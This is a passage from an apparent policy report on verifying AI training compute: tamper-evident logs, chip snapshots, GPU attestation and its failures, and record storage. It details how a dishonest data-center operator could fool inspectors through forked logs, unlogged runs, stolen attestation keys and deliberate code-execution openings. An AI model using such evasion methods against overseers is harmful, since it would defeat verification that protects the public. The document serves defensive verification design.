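The operator deposits only the root. To prove later that job C is in the log, the operator shows the inspector the record for C and two hashes, d and ab. The inspector hashes the record to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the deposited root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, proving one entry among about a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Proving one of the example site's roughly 140,000 September jobs would take 18 hashes.

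Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log of this kind and tested it on 80 million events. Their proof for a single event was 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The operator can also prove that new records were added without changing the old ones. Suppose the four records become eight. The operator supplies one hash covering the four new records, and the inspector combines it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four records are unchanged.

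Crosby and Wallach also attach searchable attributes to the tree, so the operator can prove a search result is complete. An inspector could ask for every job above 139,000 GPU-hours and check that the operator left none out. The same technique lets the operator delete old records under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else.

Job records, like very short packets, are easy to guess from their hashes, so the operator should add a long random number to each record before hashing it.

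### What each safeguard adds

| Safeguard | What it achieves | What an operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Regular deposits with inspectors | Exposes changes to anything older than the last deposit | Edit records before the deposit |
| Timestamps from an outside service | Prove that a commitment existed by a certain date, if the two sides dispute it | Timestamp several versions and show only one |
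| Signing keys that software replaces and erases | Stop a later intruder from signing entries for earlier dates | Copy the first key at the start |
| Storage that nobody can overwrite | Keeps the records themselves, where a hash only shows that they changed | Destroy the disks, or write false records to them |
| Copies held by several parties | Keep evidence available if one party loses or destroys its copy | Persuade all of them to collude |

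The method of erasing keys comes from Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). The logging machine starts with a secret key that a trusted machine also holds. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication code over the hash chain, then hashes the key to make the next one and erases the old one. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who takes over the machine on October 1 gets the current key but can't forge September's codes. The trusted machine can recompute every key from the first one and check all the codes.

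This works well against an intruder or a single rogue administrator. An operator who plans to cheat can save the first key, so the inspectors need to control the device that holds the keys or rely on their deposits.

Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record one another's latest hashes. At a shared site, the provider and its tenants could record the latest hashes of one another's logs every hour. A provider that wanted to rewrite its September records would then need its tenants to rewrite their logs too.

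Schneier and Kelsey warn that once an attacker controls a machine, it will log "whatever the attacker wants it to write". To prevent deletions, which cryptography can only reveal, they recommend write-once disks or even a paper printout. A dishonest operator controls its machines from the first day, so it can label the September run a chatbot when the job starts, and the commitment will preserve the false label, or it can run the job outside the scheduler and leave no entry at all.

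Commitments still make both lies harder to maintain. The operator has to decide what to claim before it knows which hours the inspectors will choose or which repair tickets will contradict it, and it can't adjust the records afterwards to fit.

### Before the deposit, and behind it

An operator that deposits a commitment once a month has up to a month to edit its records before committing to them. Hourly deposits would take very little storage, since a year of 32-byte hashes comes to 280 kilobytes. A site with no outside connection could send the hashes by telephone, as Schneier and Kelsey describe for their own system.

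If the operator commits to a job record only when the job ends, the record can be edited for as long as the job runs, which is 30 days for the September run. Each deposit should therefore cover jobs that have started and include a list of those still running. Communication failures will delay some deposits, and inspectors could then check more of the records from those hours.

Short intervals mostly stop second thoughts. An operator that intended to cheat from the beginning can have software write the false entries immediately.

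The operator could also keep two versions of its log and show them to different people. For example, inspectors might see a log in which a hospital group rented 125 machines, while the hospital group sees one without that rental. In Crosby and Wallach's design, every commitment carries a signature and a version number. Two different signed commitments with the same number prove that the operator has forked its log, but someone has to see both. Crosby and Wallach therefore propose that the operator publish its commitments or that the people who receive them compare them. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, points out that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, already uses the same kind of hash tree.

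A data center operator could print its latest commitment on every tenant's bill, along with proof of all the jobs recorded under that tenant's name. If the operator had hidden the September run among its tenants' accounts, any of those tenants could notice jobs they hadn't run. None of this would expose a second, accurate log that the operator kept privately for its engineers. Inspectors would learn of that log only if they found it or an employee gave it to them.

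### Snapshots taken by the chip

Catching a job that nobody logged requires a record from something the operator does not control. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early and influential design. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) would pause the chip, copy the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage, and compute their hash. The timing must be unpredictable, or the operator could swap in other weights just beforehand. The chip would either keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it, send it to a server the inspectors trust, and wait for a receipt before resuming work.

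Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read their hashes, and ask the operator for the matching weights and a transcript of the training that produced them. The transcript lists the data, settings and checkpoints, and inspectors could check it by rerunning parts of the training.

Shavit's examples assume that each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, 95 percent of the 1,000 chips in the September run would have taken at least one snapshot during the month. Inspectors would have to examine 314 random chips at the example site for a 95 percent chance of finding one of those chips. That is close to the 299 checks needed with ordinary logs, but the operator could not have edited this evidence without tampering with a chip. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, assuming 10 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten already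 count twice that many chips.

The design includes two defenses against false transcripts. Before training starts, the chip would log a hash of the planned data and settings. The operator could not prepare a false plan that leads to the snapshot, because it would not yet know the snapshot's contents. Each run would also have to start from random weights generated by an agreed method, so that a developer could not present one long run as several short ones. In reinforcement learning, however, the model generates its training data as it goes, so nobody can commit to the data in advance. Developers also often start from an existing model, so an agreement would have to let a run begin from a declared checkpoint.

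Shavit presents the design as a set of open problems. The firmware has to find the weights in memory and distinguish AI training from other workloads, such as climate modelling. Chipmakers have to ensure that chips run only approved firmware. NVIDIA once used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining. An operator with unlimited physical access can probably defeat these protections, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave visible damage, so inspectors would examine the chips in person. Many chips sold before 2023 lack the necessary features, and it may be impossible to add them.

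### Signed statements about software

No chipmaker is known to have adopted Shavit's snapshots, but recent chips offer a related feature called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines it as the hardware's signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. The measurement is essentially a hash. Attestation is part of confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a customer's data so that even the cloud provider cannot read it during use.

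*EnclaveX* (2026) describes how a customer checks an NVIDIA H100. The chip supplies keys that link back to NVIDIA through a chain of certificates, and an NVIDIA service confirms that none of the certificates has been revoked. The customer then reads the driver and firmware versions from the chip's signed report and compares them with reference values downloaded from NVIDIA. The host processor must also support this kind of check. According to *C8s* (2026), the whole check depends on that processor, and no software on the host machine can forge its reports.

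A machine could prove to an inspector that it was running an approved logging program. Baker and colleagues go further and propose that each cluster's system software issue a signed certificate for every workload. The chips would also keep a count of certificates that nobody can reduce. If the counter stood at 412 and the operator produced 411 certificates, the inspector would know that one was missing. Another counter could advance whenever a chip ran without the approved firmware, which would help catch jobs run outside the logging system. Chips would also have to check one another's certificates, because an operator could otherwise connect unmonitored chips to monitored ones. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around these proposed systems until researchers make substantial progress.

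Commercial demand is spreading the underlying technology. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has added confidential computing to a product for business customers and plans to publish its model-serving software so that auditors can inspect it. OpenAI began testing "private inference" with a few customers in late November, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026).

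Some providers of private inference publish their source code with the hash it should produce, and public logs keep the machines' certificates over time (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). An auditor can therefore check later which code ran on a given day. This is probably the closest thing in use today to the historical record an AI inspector needs, but it covers only the machines that a provider chooses to enroll.

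### How attestation fails

The most serious weakness for inspections is physical access. In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing under $1,000 reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that they extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines and used them to defeat NVIDIA's protection as well. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to fix the problem. The attacker has to open the server, which is hard for an outsider but not for a data center's operator. Designers often exclude such attacks. For example, *PAL\*M* (2026), which uses attestation to prove properties of large generative models, treats them as out of scope.

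An operator with stolen keys could sign false statements about any software on any date, but it couldn't change a hash that inspectors already held. Attested records therefore need their hashes deposited with inspectors regularly, as much as ordinary records do.

Attestation can also describe the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can redirect an attested connection to a compromised server. The protocol checks the software but not which server is answering, and none of the seven fixes the researchers tested prevented the attack. NVIDIA's attestation does not establish where a machine is either, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026). Inspectors would therefore need to match each chip's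 signing key to a serial number they had read in person at the data center.

A third problem is that approved software can do unapproved things. In November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code inside protected machines at NEAR AI, a private inference provider, even though the software loaded at launch was the expected version. Miller traces this to a function in the model-serving software that ran incoming data as code and that the company had left without a password. An operator could leave such an opening on purpose and use it to start a training run inside an attested chatbot.

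At another provider, Phala, the protection failed because a breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed it. Volunteers had reviewed both companies' software or products built on it. In its audits, one group had noted NEAR AI's missing password in August but missed the steps that made it exploitable. Four reviews since March, including Miller's own, missed a flaw in the encryption offered by Venice, a service that resells both companies' private inference. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software. Inspectors should expect to overlook such flaws too, particularly if an operator has hidden them.

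Finally, an inspector has to trust the company that made the chip. A Chinese inspectorate might doubt certificates that depend on NVIDIA's keys and reference values, and an American one would have the same doubts about Huawei. Baker and colleagues suggest dismantling a random sample of chips layer by layer, scanning them, and comparing the scans with the published design. That would be slow and expensive, and the companies would have to disclose valuable secrets.

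### What could start now

| Measure | Hardware | What the parties must agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree of job records, with hourly deposits | Any computer | Which events to log, where to send commitments, what follows a missed deposit |
| Timestamps, write-once storage, copies with other parties | Widely available | Who keeps copies, and for how long |
| Attestation of software on single GPUs | H100 or newer, with a suitable processor | Approved software, and whose keys to trust |
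| Attestation with encrypted links between GPUs | Blackwell or newer | The same |
| Snapshots of weights, certificate counters | New firmware, and probably new chips | Chip design, inspection rights, exemptions |

An operator could adopt the first two measures within months. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core in 2009, while the example site finishes a job about every 18 seconds. Telemetry produces far more data, but a single hash can cover an hour of readings from a whole machine. Companies could start before any agreement exists, which would give future inspectors protected records from before the agreement.

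Attestation depends on the chip generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, while the newer B100 encrypts both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation, which the Blackwell generation partly removes. It still says that attesting workloads for a treaty requires more research and development.

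In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes extending today's piecemeal attestation to whole data centers. The physical part would use tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls, so outsiders could tell whether anyone had opened a server. This would help against attacks like TEE.fail. Aarne says that research and precise standards are still missing, and that governments cannot write the requirement into law or a treaty without them.

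### Storing secrets for years

A commitment is useful only if the operator still has the record behind it. Job entries are small. At 2 kilobytes each, a year's worth from the example site would take up about 3.4 gigabytes. The training data and customers' prompts that inspectors need for reruns are riskier to store because they may include medical records or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues list five ways to reduce that risk.

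- Small customers could simply vouch for their own data. Hiding a large violation this way would require a great many of them to collude, and inspectors would check that a sample of them really were small. But a small customer might not notice that a smaller model than the declared one had answered its questions.
- Large customers could keep their own data and produce it on request.
- The operator could delete data quickly, perhaps within days, if checks found no discrepancy.
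- The operator could encrypt the data and keep it in a secure facility in the data owner's country.
- The operator could keep only a random sample, with the inspectors choosing from a list of hashes without seeing the data.

The last option seems the most useful for inspections that look back several years. Inspectors would draw the sample after the operator had committed to all the hashes, and the operator could then delete the rest. Keeping 1 percent of the outgoing traffic that Cankaya and colleagues estimate for a site with 100,000 accelerators would require 12.6 petabytes of storage a year instead of 1,260. For the September run, keeping 14 random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints would require about 39 terabytes instead of 2,000. Quick deletion is better suited to continuous monitoring, because inspectors who arrive a year later would find almost nothing to rerun.

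Storage cost is a minor concern. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing prompts and answers for a month adds on the order of 0.01 percent to the cost of producing them. At the prices they use, storing them for three years would add roughly 0.7 percent.

If the records are encrypted, an operator could claim to have lost the key to inconvenient evidence. To guard against this, the two sides could each hold part of the key, with both parts needed to open a file, and a third party could keep a sealed backup of each part. Schneier and Kelsey's log gives every entry its own encryption key, so the operator could open the entries in the sample and leave the rest unreadable.

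Hash functions can also become insecure over time. Schneier and Kelsey's 1998 paper lists SHA-1 as a suitable choice, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An operator who could do that might prepare a true and a false version of a record, commit to both with one hash, and decide later which to show. If an agreement relies on evidence for decades, it should require operators to hash their stored records again with a newer function, and deposit the new hashes, before the old function is broken.
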